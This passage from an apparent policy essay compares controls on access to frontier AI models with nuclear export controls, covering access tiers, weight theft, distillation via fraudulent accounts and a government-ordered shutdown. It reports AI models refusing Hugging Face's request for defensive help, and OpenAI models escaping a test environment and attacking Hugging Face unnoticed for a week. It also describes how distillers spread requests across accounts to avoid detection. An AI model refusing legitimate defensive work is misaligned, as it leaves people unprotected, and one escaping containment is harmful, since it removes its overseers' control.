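Nationality probably still mattered, since the countries in the June expansion were all friendly to the United States, according to a Financial Times list relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. They included India and Switzerland, which the American chip rules of 2025 had left out of the favoured group. An Indian organisation could therefore use one of the world's most capable models while India could not qualify for an enrichment plant. Hosted access makes it easier to include such countries because the supplier can withdraw it later.

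### Who got Astra's strongest cyber functions

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but, at first, to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

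An OpenAI spokesperson described the testers as those "responsible for protecting critical digital infrastructure" and critical infrastructure generally (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). They included the US government and companies that OpenAI had already vetted. OpenAI declined to name them.

Members of Daybreak Blue, the lower of two tiers in OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, were next in line. They must verify their identity and accept closer oversight and limits on what they may do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August, before Astra's release, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests and the Blue version answered 2 per cent. A separate model for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, answered 95 per cent. Being vetted for the lower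 tier therefore gave defenders almost no extra help with such requests.

Neither company published criteria detailed enough for an organisation to judge in advance whether it would qualify. Each could also admit or refuse a customer without consulting its competitors, whereas an NSG member should consult other members before starting a transfer.

Cautious suppliers can also fail the people they mean to protect. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Forlini, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, but they refused to help, so it turned to an open Chinese model. It could use that model only because the weights were already public.

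### Weights in the recipient's own country

A data centre in the recipient's country would keep its data under local law and give its government some bargaining power. The arrangement resembles Urenco's plant in New Mexico.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) concludes that keeping data and computing power in France might help in negotiations with Washington but could not stop it from cutting off American services. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), is more hopeful, arguing that AI companies are short of computing power and would lose more by shutting Europe out if Europe hosted a large share of it. The commentary cites Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from its competitor xAI.

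The security of the arrangement would depend on who could decrypt the weights. If the supplier kept the keys in its own country, the host country would depend on it as much as any other hosted customer. If the host country held the keys, the service could keep running through a political dispute, but a government that seized the building might also get the weights. It could then copy them as often as it liked, which it could not do with a seized enrichment plant.

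### How outsiders get in

People Anthropic had not approved were using Mythos Preview from the day it was announced. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who had been using it regularly. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they did not use it for cybersecurity, and Anthropic was investigating whether they had gained access through a vendor's systems. If so, their route would resemble that of A. Q. Khan, who obtained Urenco's designs through a contractor.

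The forum users reportedly gained access to the model, and Anthropic could withdraw that access. Theft of the weights would be much worse, because the thief could run the model without monitoring and train it to stop refusing requests. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about two weeks copies were circulating online. That model was far less capable than Mythos, but the case shows that limiting weights to approved recipients does little once one of them passes on the file.

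Theft of model weights is also harder to remedy than theft of centrifuge drawings, because the thief needs only enough suitable chips to run the model, while someone who steals drawings still has to build the centrifuges.

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed another weakness, which has no nuclear counterpart. The models escaped OpenAI's test environment without a customer or thief directing them, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack for a week. Suppliers of hosted access therefore have to contain the model as well as keep intruders out.

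### Learning from the answers

A power company can use enriched uranium as reactor fuel for 40 years without learning how to enrich it or make a centrifuge. The company can also use each kilogram only once, and inspectors can account for the fuel.

A model's answers are different because they can help train another model. In a process called distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers to many requests and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model can pick up some of the strong model's skills without acquiring its weights. Anthropic describes distillation as common and legitimate, since companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it objects to competitors doing it without permission.

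In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges focused on some of Claude's strongest skills, such as programming and reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

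This is hard to stop because each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer might also reach. The pattern becomes suspicious only when the supplier looks at many accounts together. Anthropic does not sell access in China, but these customers still got in. An enrichment supplier deals with a few governments that it knows, and none of them could pose as thousands of separate buyers.

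It is less clear how much the developers gained. Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, claims that recent Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it published no measurement of how much the answers improved any model. The French council thinks distillation "almost certainly" helped Chinese developers close much of the gap, but it also gives no figure. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, so its campaign alone is unlikely to explain the strength of its models.

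Suppliers have some defences. Anthropic has tightened its identity checks, built tools to detect suspicious patterns, and begun to share warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers. This sharing resembles the NSG's denial notifications. Anthropic is also trying to make its answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. That will be difficult, because clear, well-reasoned answers are valuable both to customers and for training.

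To build a rival by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, a developer still needs engineers, a model to improve and chips to train it on. Anthropic argues that limits on chips therefore slow distillation too. If so, hosted access protects a model better against customers who lack the means to train their own than against the competitors most likely to copy it.

### The switch

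Canada complained that the buyer of a black-box plant depends on its supplier for new machines. Customers of a hosted AI model depend on the supplier every time they use it, as Anthropic's customers discovered on 12 June 2026.

That afternoon the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5, a related model for selected organisations. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had apparently learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The company considered the problem minor and disagreed with the order, but obeyed it.

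Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 went first to American organisations that the government had approved, while Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with officials. Anthropic had chosen the recipients of Mythos Preview on its own, but it needed official approval for those of Mythos 5.

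European politicians reacted angrily. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported.

The immediate damage was probably small. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI sold a comparable model without restrictions, open models were only months behind, and European governments had not yet built American AI deeply into their services. A longer interruption would do more damage as those governments come to rely more on American AI. Reactor operators have more time to adapt to an interruption, because they can store fuel and a loaded reactor can run for a year or more, whereas users of a hosted model cannot store answers to questions that have not come up yet.

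### Guarantees and shares

A promise from the supplier would not have helped in June, because Anthropic could not refuse a government order. The guarantee would have to come from the government, as in the British scheme for nuclear fuel. A government guarantee would have protected Anthropic's foreign customers, since the order concerned a flaw in the model and not anything they had done. The United States would almost certainly want an exception for emergencies, but it could address the Commission's complaint by agreeing to apply any emergency shutdown to Americans too.

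An AI version of a fuel bank is harder to design than a nuclear one. A trusted third party could hold a copy of the weights and run the model if the supplier withdrew, but it would become another target for thieves. The third party could hold an older model to reduce the risk, though customers could get much the same insurance from an open model they can already download.

Buying a stake in a supplier offers less protection than it seems to. Areva owned half of its centrifuge manufacturer, but its supply was secure partly because of a treaty. Iran owned a share in Eurodif and got no uranium from it. A European government with shares in Anthropic would need a treaty with Washington, because the shares would not exempt the government from an American export order.

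AI Frontiers recommends that Europe also seek guaranteed early access to new models, pool its purchases with countries such as Japan and Canada, and develop models of its own. Developing its own models would be very expensive. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Would paragraph 7(c) work for AI?

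Paragraph 7(c) lets partners share an unproven enrichment method until the prototype stage. An AI version of this rule might let researchers from several countries work on new training methods and then restrict access to the resulting models.

The main difficulty is deciding when to stop sharing. AI developers constantly train small models to test whether a method will work at large scale. Under a literal reading of paragraph 7(c), each of these would count as a prototype, and cooperation would end almost as soon as it began. Stopping only when a dangerous capability appears would be too late. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating only after it had built and tested the model, and by then any partners would have known how to train it. Governments could instead set the limit by the amount of computing used in training, as the 2025 US rules did for weights. Developers know that figure in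 advance, but it is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do.

Partners would also keep what they had learned if access ended, as with laser enrichment, and in AI they could probably use it sooner. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, even without access to its research. Partners who already knew the training methods could presumably build such models sooner.

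AI companies currently do roughly the reverse of paragraph 7(c). They keep their training methods secret and sell hosted access to the finished model. Governments also want to see models late in development rather than at the start. According to the French council, an American executive order of 2 June 2026 calls on companies to give the government 30 days of access before public release.

Early sharing makes more sense for safety research. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which would help them compare weaknesses without revealing how to train a stronger model. Some safety research is also sensitive, because details of how a supplier detects misuse could help people evade it.

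Any cut-off by nationality would also divide the companies' own staff. The June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and AI Frontiers considered them so important that keeping the order in force would have been like telling the company to stop developing models. AI companies could instead have people cleared individually, as under the Paris agreement on centrifuges, but they would need the clearances before the research began.
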